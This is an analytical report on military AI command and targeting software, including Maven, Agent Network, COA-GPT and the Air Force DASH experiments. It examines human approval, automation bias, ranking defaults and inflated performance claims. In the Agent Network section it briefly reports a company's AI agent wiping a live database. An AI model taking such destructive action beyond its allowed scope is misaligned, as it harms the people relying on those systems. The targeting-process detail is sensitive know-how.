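# Automated military command: software that updates plans and issues tasking orders, and the role of human approval

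## Plans, tasking orders and who approves them

Command and control is how commanders direct forces. They work out what is happening, decide what to do, give orders and check the results. Armed forces have used computers in this process since the 1950s, but one piece of software can now cover more of it. Current systems gather intelligence on a single screen, recommend targets or plans, match them with units and send those units their orders. These systems work within procedures that were developed for paper, telephones and large staffs, and the software is hard to judge without knowing those procedures.

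NATO and the United States define command and control slightly differently. *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025) reports that the NATO definition covers the authority, responsibilities and activities of commanders, including carrying out orders. The American definition starts from the authority of a "properly designated commander" over the forces under that person. Both definitions give the authority to a commander, although other people do most of the work.

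Those people are the staff, the officers who collect information, work out options, write the orders and track what happens next. The U.S. Army's *Staff Facilitation of Commander Decision Making in LSCO* (large-scale combat operations) says that one of a staff's primary functions is to help the commander make accurate and timely decisions. It adds that staffs in recent exercises often failed to supply the information this requires.

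Under *JP 3-30*, the American joint manual for air operations, planners draw up one or more courses of action, each a complete option for carrying out the mission, and check that each is feasible and acceptable. They play each one through against the enemy's most likely and most dangerous responses, compare the results, and brief the air commander on the option they prefer. The commander may choose among several alternatives or simply approve the staff's recommendation, depending partly on how closely he or she has followed the work. The choice then goes for approval to the joint force commander, who leads the land, sea and air forces together.

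So commanders were approving single recommendations long before an AI system produced any. But a commander can ask a staff officer why she dropped the second option, and can assess her judgement over months. Whether users can do anything comparable with software depends on the system and on how much time they have.

### From plan to order

A plan sets out what a force would do under certain assumptions, and an order commits the force to doing it. The Civil Air Patrol, the US Air Force's civilian auxiliary, teaches that "Orders contain facts. Plans contain assumptions." Its standard operation order has five paragraphs, covering the situation, the mission, execution, supply and administration, and command and communications. A warning order goes out earlier so that units can start preparing. A fragmentary order carries changes, so the staff don't have to rewrite the whole document.

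The distinction between a plan and an order is not always sharp. According to *Combat Orders*, part of an older US Army manual, a commander may issue a plan that becomes an order at a specified time or when stated contingencies arise. For example, a commander could decide on Monday that a counterattack will begin if the enemy crosses a certain river, and a crossing on Wednesday would then set the force moving. Giving permission in advance, for conditions that may or may not occur, is therefore an old practice.

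A tasking order is more specific than a plan. It tells a unit which mission to carry out, with the target or task, the time and the means. One document can hold many of these assignments. The best-known example, the air tasking order, assigns all air missions in a theatre for one 24-hour period. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes what planners must decide before they can write any line of it. If the target is a building, the choice of weapon depends on whether the aim is to disable the building temporarily, disable it permanently or destroy what is inside. Planners then need an aircraft that can carry the weapon past the air defences, a crew, and perhaps an escort, electronic jamming and a rescue team on call. All of these aircraft need tankers to refuel them. The best match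 is often unavailable, so planners have to rework these choices. The finished order goes out with "special instructions" on procedures, airspace rules and radio communication.

Doing this for hundreds of targets takes about 72 hours, and approval is spread across that period. Under *JP 3-30*, the joint force commander decides how much of the air effort each priority gets. The same commander, or a representative such as a coordination board, approves the ranked list of targets. The air commander turns these decisions into numbers of flights, and a production team builds the air tasking order and sends it out. By the time a pilot reads a line of the order, several people have approved some part of it, and they may have been looking at quite different things.

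### Planned and unexpected targets

All of that assumes there is time. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, separates deliberate targeting, where there is time to put a target into a plan or an air tasking order, from dynamic targeting, which handles targets that staffs identify too late for that and changes to targets already in the plan. The distinction is based on time, and the manual calls it a mistake to equate deliberate targeting with fixed targets and dynamic targeting with mobile ones. A revision of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication (JP) 3-60* replaced the earlier terms "planned" and "immediate" with "deliberate" and "dynamic."

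The Air Force manual gives an example of a planned strike that becomes urgent. A land commander wants a bridge destroyed at a particular hour to trap enemy troops. Then the enemy moves faster than expected and is about to use the bridge to attack, so somebody has to find an aircraft at once.

The chain of approval is shorter for unexpected targets. *JP 3-30* lets the air commander redirect aircraft that the other services have made available, before launch or in flight, and delegate that power to mission commanders on the ground or in airborne command aircraft. The operations centre must be notified of every redirected mission. The manual also warns planners to check that a redirected aircraft carries the right weapons and fuses for its new target.

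Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that air forces hold back only a few aircraft for emergent targets. If a commander suddenly wants dozens of targets moved up from next week to tomorrow, the reserve is too small to handle them and it is too late to swap those targets into the plan. Faster software has its clearest appeal in this situation, which also leaves people the least time to check its recommendations.

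The commander remains responsible for targeting even when it happens quickly. Air Force doctrine treats targeting as a command function that requires the commander's oversight, and it calls for input from intelligence staff, operators, planners and military lawyers. If a strike is likely to harm civilians beyond a set threshold or have serious political effects, doctrine classes the target as sensitive, which triggers national-level notification rules.

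### Autonomous weapons and command software

Public argument about military AI has often centred on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. The land mine is a crude precursor. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*, retired Lieutenant General Ross Coffman described a more modern version, a weapon that fires automatically when its AI-enabled sensor detects movement.

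A command system, by contrast, directs other units, whose weapons may be entirely conventional. Most of this software is decision support, meaning that it gathers data and recommends or prepares decisions that a person is meant to take. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that people should stop discussing command systems and autonomous weapons under one name, because a criticism of one type of system will not always transfer to another. They are right, and the same is true of defences. Showing that a command system is not an autonomous weapon answers the objections to autonomous weapons, but the command system may still have problems of its own.

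In a hypothetical artillery headquarters, software scans drone video and marks sixty objects as probable rocket launchers. It ranks them, pairs the highest-ranked one with a nearby battery that has suitable shells, and shows the pairing to the duty officer. The officer looks at the image for twenty seconds and approves. The software then sends the order to a gun crew, which loads, aims and fires.

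The scene is invented, but its parts come from real systems. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes public Pentagon demonstrations of Maven, the US military's main AI-enabled command and targeting software. In these demonstrations, a user selects a target that AI has detected, compares the available strike assets by time, distance and fuel, and orders the strike. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco add that once a person approves, Maven automatically sends target information and fire orders to artillery units.

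In the invented case, a person approved the strike and other people fired the gun, so no autonomous weapon was involved. But software determined which of sixty objects came first, which battery would shoot, and what the officer saw during those twenty seconds. If the object was a farm truck, the gun crew was unlikely to notice, because it was working from coordinates. To the extent that the officer relied on the software, the decision to kill shifted toward it.

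The example alone cannot settle how far that is. An officer with a clear picture, enough time and real freedom to refuse might well have noticed that the truck was mislabelled, and a tired human analyst might have mislabelled it too. CSIS is hopeful that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without loss of rigour or judgement, because people validate the labels that AI produces. Wood and colleagues list the opposite worries, including automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without enough checking. They disagree about what officers actually do with the twenty seconds, and evidence can help answer that.

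David Deptula, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the principal attack planner for the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose that what matters most is whether AI supports the "kill chain", the process of finding and striking targets, or controls it. The distinction is sound in principle, but it is difficult to say where support ended and control began in the artillery headquarters.

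Discussions of the human role mostly use three phrases. A person is "in the loop" when the system cannot act until that person approves. A person is "on the loop" when the system acts by itself while that person watches and can stop it. People are "out of the loop" when the system acts and nobody can intervene.

These labels are too coarse for command software. They describe a single loop, but the artillery example has at least three: picking the object, picking the battery and releasing the order. The duty officer was in the loop for releasing the order but hardly involved in picking the object. The labels also leave out how long the person had, what information was on the screen and whether refusing was practical. One machine can also change category when its operating mode changes. The Patriot and Aegis air defence systems of the 1980s could engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically,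 but only when their operators had activated that mode. It is more informative to ask which action needed approval, and whether that meant approval before action, a veto within a set time or a standing authorisation.

### How command was computerised

Automation of command began with air defence, because bombers left so little time to respond. In the late 1950s the US Air Force began operating SAGE, a network that fed radar reports into large central computers and helped operators direct interceptor aircraft. Some command work was also done from the air. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, traces the practice of putting radar and "battle managers" in the same aircraft to the Korean War. Battle managers task and retask other aircraft as the fight changes. Decision support systems followed in the 1970s. Wood and colleagues describe the early ones as intricate decision trees, to which developers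 gradually added expert knowledge. Computers also took over much of the clerical work of the air tasking order but did not shorten its 72-hour cycle, which Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco trace back to the Vietnam War.

By the 2010s the United States had more sensors than it could use. CSIS recounts that drones over Iraq and Afghanistan sometimes filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage, and that analysts had to consult separate systems that did not exchange data easily. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. From 2019 it pursued a wider goal, Joint All-Domain Command and Control, which was to link the sensors and headquarters of all the services, and later those of allies. Many programmes contributed to this goal, and progress was patchy. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found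 that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide the effort and was not tracking progress toward concrete goals.

Today's AI systems grew partly out of that effort. Developers train them on large amounts of data instead of writing rules by hand, as they did for earlier systems, and some include language models that users can question in ordinary English. Trabucco and Larsen see a shift, visible in Ukraine and Gaza, from AI inside individual weapons to AI in the planning and command of whole operations. Maven has spread furthest in the American forces. By September 2026, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026), every US combatant command was using it, and the Pentagon was extending it to logistics, supply chains and budget data.

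### From data to transmitted order

A military decision passes through much the same steps whatever software is used. The example of the bridge that the enemy reached too early illustrates them.

1. **Data.** Drone video and reports from ground units show a column approaching the bridge hours ahead of time.
2. **Recommendation.** A staff officer, or a program, proposes striking the bridge now instead of tonight.
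3. **Plan.** The proposal becomes a workable course of action, with a weapon, a route and a check for civilians nearby.
4. **Assignment.** Two aircraft already in the air have suitable bombs and enough fuel, so the mission goes to them.
5. **Approval.** The air commander, or someone with delegated authority, says yes.
6. **Transmitted order.** The new tasking reaches the crews.
7. **Revision.** The target those aircraft were meant to hit goes back on the list, and the staff reworks the rest of the day around the gap.

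In real operations, approval can come before assignment or happen several times, and a revision can restart the whole sequence. Software can also do much of the work at one step and none at the next, so a person who signs at step five may be relying on four earlier steps that they did not see.

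## How command dashboards turn data into recommendations

The new software is used mostly for the first two of those steps, the data and the recommendation. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found no agreed definition of an AI decision support system, so they define one as a system that performs all six functions in the table, which gives an example of each from Maven. Some of the examples come from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven with software companies.

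| Function | What the software does | Example from Maven |
|---|---|---|
| Ingest | Takes in data of many kinds and connects it | US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, had it drawing on 179 data sources in 2024 |
| Generate | Works out information suited to one user's job | It ranks the aircraft or units that could carry out a strike |
| Enable | Lets users build their own displays and reports | Several senior headquarters brief from it directly instead of making slides |
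| Automate | Carries out routine steps after a decision | It sends fire orders to artillery units once a person approves |
| Share | Gives other users a filtered view of the same data | It restricts data by role and clearance, which helped NATO members join a 2023 exercise |
| Interface | Exchanges data directly with older systems | It connects to the system that the Army and Marines use to command artillery |

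None of the six functions concerns who makes the decision, so two systems could fit the definition equally well and leave very different amounts of the decision-making to their users. The definition also isn't specific to targeting, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco spend much of their paper on ammunition deliveries.

### From sensor to target list

Maven's data includes drone video, satellite and radar images, intercepted signals and documents. Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, also lists troop records and the state of supplies. CSIS quotes Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven, as saying that before Maven, staff spent about 97 percent of their time getting the data and 3 percent analysing it.

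Computer-vision models, which developers train on labelled pictures to recognise objects such as trucks or launchers, then search the images. No staff could search this many images by hand. In 2022 the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. When a model finds a possible target, a yellow box appears around it on the user's screen, and a person is supposed to confirm or correct the label.

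The first versions worked badly. *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026) includes an account of an early deployment in Somalia by Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a history of Project Maven. The software assessed every video frame separately, so labels flickered on and off as it detected an object in one frame and missed it in the next. It also marked far too much, and analysts soon stopped using it. The project then sent someone who understood the analysts' work to sit with them and adjust the software. Eventually an algorithm picked out a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen. Even so, Manson calls the system "extremely shonky for years after that".

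A yellow box means little until somebody connects it with other information. Suppose a drone films a large truck in a field at nine o'clock. Ten minutes later, a sensor picks up a military radio signal from the same field, and a satellite image from the day before shows the field empty. Together on one map, these make it more likely that the truck is a launcher that arrived overnight. Language models now help make these connections. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that they can take in thousands of detections and find patterns across time. An anonymous official at the same agency estimated that they made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. The estimate does not measure accuracy.

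Users can also question the language models directly. In a 2023 demonstration by Palantir, an analyst typed questions about the battlefield, received several proposed courses of action and moved one forward in the same window. CSIS notes that Palantir was still planning these features at the time. Citing unpublished Palantir documents, CSIS says Maven's current tools include one that analyses files users upload and another that gives assistants access to an organisation's own data. When CSIS was writing in 2026, the underlying model was still Anthropic's Claude. By then Anthropic and the Pentagon had fallen out over limits on surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump had given federal agencies six months to stop using Claude. CSIS said it was unclear which model would replace it.

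In the 18th Airborne Corps' exercises, as Probasco describes them, soldiers identified and located possible targets, narrowed them down to the lawful ones, prioritized those and assigned them to firing units. Maven highlighted images for intelligence analysts and sent what they confirmed to the officers who choose targets, then to the firing units, and finally back to the analysts, who assessed the damage. Requests to strike also went up the chain of command through Maven.

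Software can rank both the weapons for a strike and the targets themselves, but its ranking of weapons is better documented. According to CSIS, an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other means available for a given strike. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that software of this class can give a corps-level fires officer a list of likely threats and their priority for attack. But in Probasco's account of the exercises, prioritising is something the soldiers practised, and it is unclear from public descriptions how much of it Maven does.

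The dashboard shows the user a map of detections, friendly forces and civilian populations, along with a short list of ways to strike whatever they have selected. In *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, Rozouvan reports that Palantir representatives said parts of the process can run automatically up to the point where a person approves a target and the system links the sensor to the weapon. In trials, soldiers gave that approval on a phone or tablet.

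### What the list leaves out

By the time an officer sees a recommendation, the software has discarded most of the alternatives. In an invented example, a valley contains 1,000 vehicles, 20 of which are rocket launchers. A detector on a sensitive setting finds 18 of the launchers but also flags 49 harmless vehicles. The officer has 67 flagged vehicles to review, and nearly three in four are false alarms. Checking them all is exhausting, so somebody raises the detection threshold. The detector now flags 24 vehicles, 14 of which are launchers.

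The second list misses six launchers instead of two, yet it looks much better and would probably make the officer trust the software more. An officer can reject a wrong box but has no way of noticing a launcher the software didn't mark. Whoever chose the threshold, perhaps months earlier and in a different building, decided how many false alarms on civilian trucks to accept in order to miss fewer launchers.

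The order in which a dashboard lists options can also affect the officer's choice. Suppose a rocket battery could hit one of those launchers in four minutes with a large warhead, and an aircraft could hit it in fifteen with a much smaller bomb. The battery comes first if the list is sorted by time, and the aircraft comes first if it is sorted by expected harm to people nearby. Both lists are accurate and leave the choice to the officer, but an officer in a hurry may not read past the first option. *Team reduces civilian casualties with exact targeting* (Stutz, 2003) describes how targeting staff in Iraq in 2003 had to estimate the likely harm to civilians before a strike and look for ways to reduce it, including a different weapon. CSIS mentions time, distance and fuel as criteria in the Pentagon's demonstrations of Maven. There may be others, but the default sorting criterion will have more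 influence than one a user has to look for.

Missing data has a similar effect. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that the US military keeps much of its information about its own ammunition, aircraft and crews in local spreadsheets. If a battery's stocks are not in the system, the software can't recommend that battery with any confidence, however well placed it is.

Even the way software draws a detection can affect how well an analyst can check it. Manson recalls that the Maven team had to choose between marking a person with a box and covering the person with a coloured blob. The blob risked hiding whatever was on the person's shoulder, so an analyst asked to confirm the label might not have been able to see whether it was a weapon.

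Staff officers have always decided what reaches the commander, often by worse methods than software uses. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that at nearly every command they visited, somebody joked that Microsoft Office was the primary weapon system. They describe air planners who kept target lists in separate copies of the same spreadsheet. If new information moved a building onto the no-strike list, a planner with yesterday's copy could still send an aircraft to bomb it. A single shared list fixes that problem, but a bad rule in shared software can rank the wrong targets first in every headquarters that uses it, while a careless officer mostly affects his own headquarters.

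Users can catch some problems themselves. Probasco reports that soldiers noticed when changing weather made the algorithms less accurate, worked with the developers to improve them, and sometimes switched algorithms off. They could do this because they saw the results getting worse. A missed launcher or an unhelpful sorting rule is much harder to notice. The Pentagon has not published how often Maven's users pick something other than the first option, which would be helpful to know. Until it does, "a person approved it" describes only the last step, and the settings that produced the list deserve at least as much scrutiny as the approval.

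### Agent Network

In Maven's public demonstrations, a user selects a detection and then looks for a way to strike it. The Pentagon wants the software to start earlier, before a user asks for anything. In June 2026 it launched Agent Network, which uses agents (software built on an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks for a user). According to the main official account, the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, these agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn their findings into options for commanders "within seconds". The Pentagon's digital and AI office runs the project with the commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, supply the technology.

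According to the same release, Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and commanders stay in charge of every decision. Taken literally, this rules out an autonomous weapon, but the software could still do a great deal of selecting in the ordinary sense. If agents search thousands of reports and present three options, the commander chooses only among those three. It is therefore important to know what the agents leave out and whether the commander can find it again. A press release is also weak evidence of how a system behaves. This one is written mostly in the future tense and includes no results from the testing planned during development and fielding.

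Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* cites Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company SAP, who doubts that agents are ready for the job. Language models produce text in small pieces, called tokens, and perform a limited number of operations for each one. Sikka argues that if a task needs more computation than that allows, the model cannot work out the answer and will produce something false. This argument is sound for a model working on its own within a fixed length of output, but an agent can take more steps or hand a calculation to ordinary software. The argument is therefore a reason to test agents on the actual task, but it doesn't show that they will fail.

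The worry about supervision seems more serious. Illia Pashkov, who founded SINT Labs and edits a publication about agents, told Defense One that he had watched agents do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon, but he also mentioned a company whose agent wiped a live database. He said agents can't detect their own mistakes unless someone sets them up carefully. A Pentagon intelligence security official outside the project described great enthusiasm for letting staff build their own agents, but conceded that tracking how each one performs is a major challenge. An officer who receives an option within seconds may therefore have no quick way to learn which agent produced it or how often that agent has been right.

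### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known claim about Maven is that it let 20 people do targeting work that took 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco repeat it, date the achievement to 2022 and use "20 do the work of 2,000" as a benchmark for other military tasks. CSIS dates the same result to the exercises in 2023 and 2024.

Both accounts go back to Probasco's 2024 study, which is worded more carefully. She writes that the 18th Airborne Corps, with roughly 20 people in its cell, matched the performance of the 2003 cell for urgent targets, whereas the earlier cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members". Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise. She gives no source for the 2,000 and no performance figures for either cell, and she considered the details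 of Maven's use unsuitable for publication.

Records from 2003 suggest that the larger number in the comparison, about 2,000 people, describes the whole air operations centre rather than the cell within it. Orban puts the cell at 25 people in *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility*, an Air Force article from the time. The U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), a statistical summary of the campaign, counts 1,966 people in the centre on 21 March 2003. The figure of 2,000 probably comes from this count, although neither Probasco nor the Air Force makes the connection.

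Over 30 days, those 1,966 people ran an entire air campaign of more than 41,000 flights, including its refuelling and airspace control. Only 156 missions went after the most urgent class of targets, which covered enemy leaders, terrorists and weapons of mass destruction. Another 686 went after other targets that emerged too late to be included in the plan.

The two cells had 25 and 20 people, but a comparison of everybody involved would also have to count the people who support the 20, and nobody has published that number. They include the analysts and satellite operators who supply the data, as well as the companies that worked on Maven. Probasco found at least 21 of these companies, and possibly as many as 70, with some of their engineers sitting beside the soldiers during exercises.

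The 25 people in the 2003 cell could not have done the job alone. Orban says that they worked with other planners in the centre before any attack went ahead, and if Maven has replaced much of that help, the saving is real and could be large. But the jobs were different. The 2003 cell directed aircraft in a war, across an area of about 500 by 700 miles, while the Army exercises centred on artillery and moved from simulations to live rounds at practice targets. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco themselves call air tasking significantly more complex than the Army's process. The 2003 cell could also work quickly, according to one of its officers, who told Orban that it had sometimes got support to special forces within two or three minutes.

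Maven probably lets a small team handle work that used to need a much bigger one. The evidence doesn't support a hundredfold saving, and cutting a headquarters staff on that basis would be a mistake.

Probasco reports that, based on these exercises, Army leaders want to reach 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour, counting both the targets they choose and the ones they dismiss. If 20 people shared this work and did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

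### From 20,000 users to more than 100,000

Maven spread quickly once it left the 18th Airborne Corps. In May 2024 Palantir won a five-year contract to extend it to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in a region or a field such as transport (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). A year later it had 20,000 active users. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, told a conference on 22 September 2026 that about 50,000 people were using Maven in January and that the number passed 100,000 after the war with Iran began (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

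CSIS reached its figure of roughly 80,000 users, from earlier in 2026, by extrapolating from the 20,000 in May 2025, using Palantir's claim that the user base doubles every six months. Based on Mazol's numbers, that claim seems to have been about right. But the numbers don't show how many users work on targets, and the total includes a growing number who use Maven for supplies and other routine staff work.

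The Pentagon has made a long-term commitment to Maven. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that it become a program of record, which gives it a regular place in the defence budget, and the department's 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network. Vincent reports that the Marine Corps has offered accounts since 1 October to authorised staff at every level of the units covered. The Coast Guard is also pursuing Maven (Harper, 2026, *Coast Guard's updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*). Some NATO allies already use it, and Poland signed its own contract in November (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI*). As more customers adopt Maven, Palantir's choices about ranking and display affect more people.

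### Delta and Chinese systems

Volunteers started Ukraine's Delta system after Russia's first attack on the country in 2014, and the Defence Ministry later took it over. It puts reports from drones, scouts and other sources on a shared map that units can open on an ordinary laptop or tablet. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco group it broadly with Maven and Israel's Lavender because all three use software and AI to sift intelligence from many sources for military decisions, usually about targets, but they add that the systems differ substantially. One difference is that Delta had to be useful to small units in a war already under way, while the Pentagon spent years trying to connect headquarters that had separate networks. In December 2024, Kateryna Bondar of CSIS asked in a paper whether Ukraine already has the kind of connected command system that the Pentagon has been pursuing since 2019.

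Much less is public about China. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say only that it is experimenting with AI decision support at both the strategic and the tactical level, which would range from national leaders down to units in the field. They cite a February 2026 study by their own centre, *China's Military AI Wish List*. A list of what an army wants is poor evidence of what its officers already use, so it would be unwise to assume either that China uses an equivalent of Maven daily or that it doesn't. The same caution applies when American officials cite Chinese progress as a reason to move faster.

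## How well software writes battle plans

Besides ranking weapons for a single target, software now drafts entire courses of action. Most of the public evidence on how good these drafts are comes from short experiments that the US Air Force has run in Las Vegas since 2025.

### Generating, checking and ranking

Suppose a commander needs an enemy radar out of action by 2 pm so that transport aircraft can pass, and forbids flights over a neighbouring country. The first part is the commander's intent, a short statement of what an operation must achieve and why. The flight ban is a constraint. The planner also needs to know what is available, here two fighters with 90 minutes of fuel, a tanker, and a ship with six cruise missiles left.

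The software generates candidate plans and checks each one. Flying the fighters straight there and back takes 80 minutes, which leaves 10 minutes of fuel when the safety rules demand 20, so the software rejects that plan or repairs it by adding the tanker. Another candidate fires four of the ship's missiles. Both of the remaining plans meet the deadline and avoid the forbidden airspace, so the software has to rank them. It might take the chance of success in percent, subtract two points for each percentage point of risk to the crew, and subtract one point for each missile:

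- Fighters with tanker: 90 − (2 × 5) − 0 = 80
- Ship's missiles: 80 − (2 × 0) − 4 = 76

The fighters rank first when the penalty for crew risk is two points. If someone sets the penalty at four, the fighters' score drops to 70 and the missiles rank first instead. A commander who sees only the ranking won't know that it depended on the penalty.

Developers build such planners in two main ways. An optimisation planner works from a mathematical description of the choices, the limits on them and a score to maximise. It searches through combinations of choices and, if programmed correctly, never breaks a limit in the description. It also ignores anything the description leaves out. A planner built on a language model reads the order and the intelligence summary as ordinary text and writes a plan in reply. Officers can redirect it with a sentence, and nobody has to turn the situation into equations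 first. But the plan's fuel figures are not guaranteed to add up, so other software or a person has to check them.

Some tools combine language models with other decision software. Raft, which took part in the Air Force's experiments, describes its product in Defense and Munitions as a decision engine working alongside language models. In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) recommend combining rule-based systems with systems that learn directly from data. They write that rule-based systems are easier to interpret, while systems that learn from data are faster but harder to justify to a commander. Even though two of the three work for South Korea's defence establishment, they found few public evaluations of complete planning systems, because armies keep the details secret.

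### COA-GPT

COA-GPT, which the US Army Research Laboratory built on a language model, is one of the few planners with a detailed public test. In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo a mission, a description of the terrain, the position of every unit and excerpts from military doctrine. The model had to order each friendly unit either to move to a point and fight whatever was in the way, or to attack a particular enemy unit. It produced a plan within seconds, and users could ask for changes in plain English.

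The researchers tested the plans in a modified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. Sixteen friendly units had to cross a river and defeat 17 enemy units. The score went up by 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and down by 10 for each retreat over a bridge and each friendly unit lost. Each version of the system wrote five plans, and the researchers ran each plan ten times.

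COA-GPT outscored the earlier AI programs on average when it worked from text alone and without human help. One of those programs had needed 112,000 simulated battles of training. After human feedback, the best version of COA-GPT scored 3.4 percent lower on average than a human expert. The feedback was substantial. One comment supplied a good part of a plan by telling the system to send only the scout to a particular bridge and to split most of the other units into two groups, one for each enemy artillery position.

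COA-GPT also lost more friendly units than the other methods. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this was because it gave each unit a single order at the start, while the human expert and the other programs kept directing their units throughout. The scoring makes these losses easy to overlook, since a unit that crosses a bridge and is then destroyed scores zero, the same as one that never moved. The enemy was also easy to plan against because its ground units went to fixed defensive positions and its aircraft flew a set patrol.

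The Army still uses COA-GPT for research. In July 2026 it was part of a large exercise at Fort Irwin, California, where leaders could direct the software by drawing on a shared map. According to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), the goal is to cut planning from days or hours to seconds. The Army published that announcement during the exercise, and it includes no performance results.

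### The first two DASH experiments

The Air Force's series of software tests is called DASH, for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. It is based on a model that splits command and control into 52 decisions, 13 of which belong to battle managers, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*. Each DASH in 2025 tested software for one of those 13 decisions.

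The events last two weeks. Battle managers first work through a scenario with their usual tools while programmers watch. The programmers then write software to help them and test it in further simulations, often sitting next to the people who will use it. The Air Force keeps everything unclassified so that more companies can take part.

In DASH 1, an Air Force experiment in April 2025, American and Canadian personnel made decisions seven times faster with AI and found three times as many valid solutions. The AI made about as many errors as people did. These are the Air Force's initial figures, reported in Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. The same staff did the AI round second, on a similar scenario, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

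DASH 2, in July 2025, was about choosing the best available weapon system for a target. Six companies and a team of Air Force programmers took part. The choices included aircraft, Army missile defence batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber capabilities, and the software returned a ranked list, often with reasons. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the project, said people produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in about eight seconds.

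Breaking Defense calculated that the software was 400 times faster per plan. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind DASH, gave a figure of sixteen times faster in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. The Air Force hasn't explained the difference. The two figures may be based on timing different things, since a crew that receives ten options in eight seconds still has to read them and choose. The useful figure for a commander is the time it takes somebody to make a sound decision, and it isn't clear that either of these measures that.

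Claude also said that some of the software's plans would not have worked as written. His example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a plan that chose an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. In a list of plans, it would look as good as the others to anyone who did not know the weapon. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who then commanded the squadron that hosts DASH, gave a likely reason in DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series*. He said some tools reached wrong answers because the Air Force had not given them any weather data, whereas a person would have considered the weather without prompting.

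Ohlund said the software's overall error rate was about the same as people's. One company's recommendations were valid about 70 percent of the time, and he said that a single fix would have raised this above 90 percent. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At 70 percent validity, 6,000 solutions would include 1,800 bad ones. The software ranks its solutions, so nobody would read them all, and the important measure is how often the top few are sound. The Air Force has not published that figure, and how well officers can spot bad solutions is a separate question.

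### 97 percent against 48 percent

DASH 3, held in September 2025, required complete courses of action and produced the best-known result. Seven teams supplied tools, and the military participants came from the United States, Canada and Britain. They had to plan an air strike, find new bases for aircraft whose own had been damaged, investigate a strange electromagnetic signal and protect a Navy ship that was adrift. Deb Henley, an Air Force public affairs writer, reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people typically took around 19 minutes and the software less than a minute. Of the people's options, 48 percent were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 97 percent for the best tool.

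The Air Force has not published a definition of "viable and tactically valid". Ohlund said the tools took account of risk, fuel, time, routes and the mix of forces, so a plan that failed on one of these presumably counted as invalid. The Air Force judged the plans itself, and it hasn't said how many it judged or whether the judges knew which ones came from software. As far as the public accounts show, the plans were scored without being tested against an opposing force.

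The 97 percent figure is the score of the best of several tools, and picking the winner after the test exaggerates how good it is. If judges marked 30 plans from each of seven equally good tools, and each tool's plans were valid 80 percent of the time in the long run, the top scorer would average about 90 percent by luck alone. The Air Force compared its winner with the typical human result, not the best human crew, and published no scores for the other tools. Luck is very unlikely to explain the 49-point gap, but a commander who buys one of these tools should expect it to score below 97 percent.

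The conditions also favoured the software. Ohlund described them in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately gave participants unfamiliar problems, one hour to solve them, about 20 pages of briefing documents and a lot of pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People forgot or misremembered what they had read. The company behind the winning tool had reformatted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance so that its software could use them.

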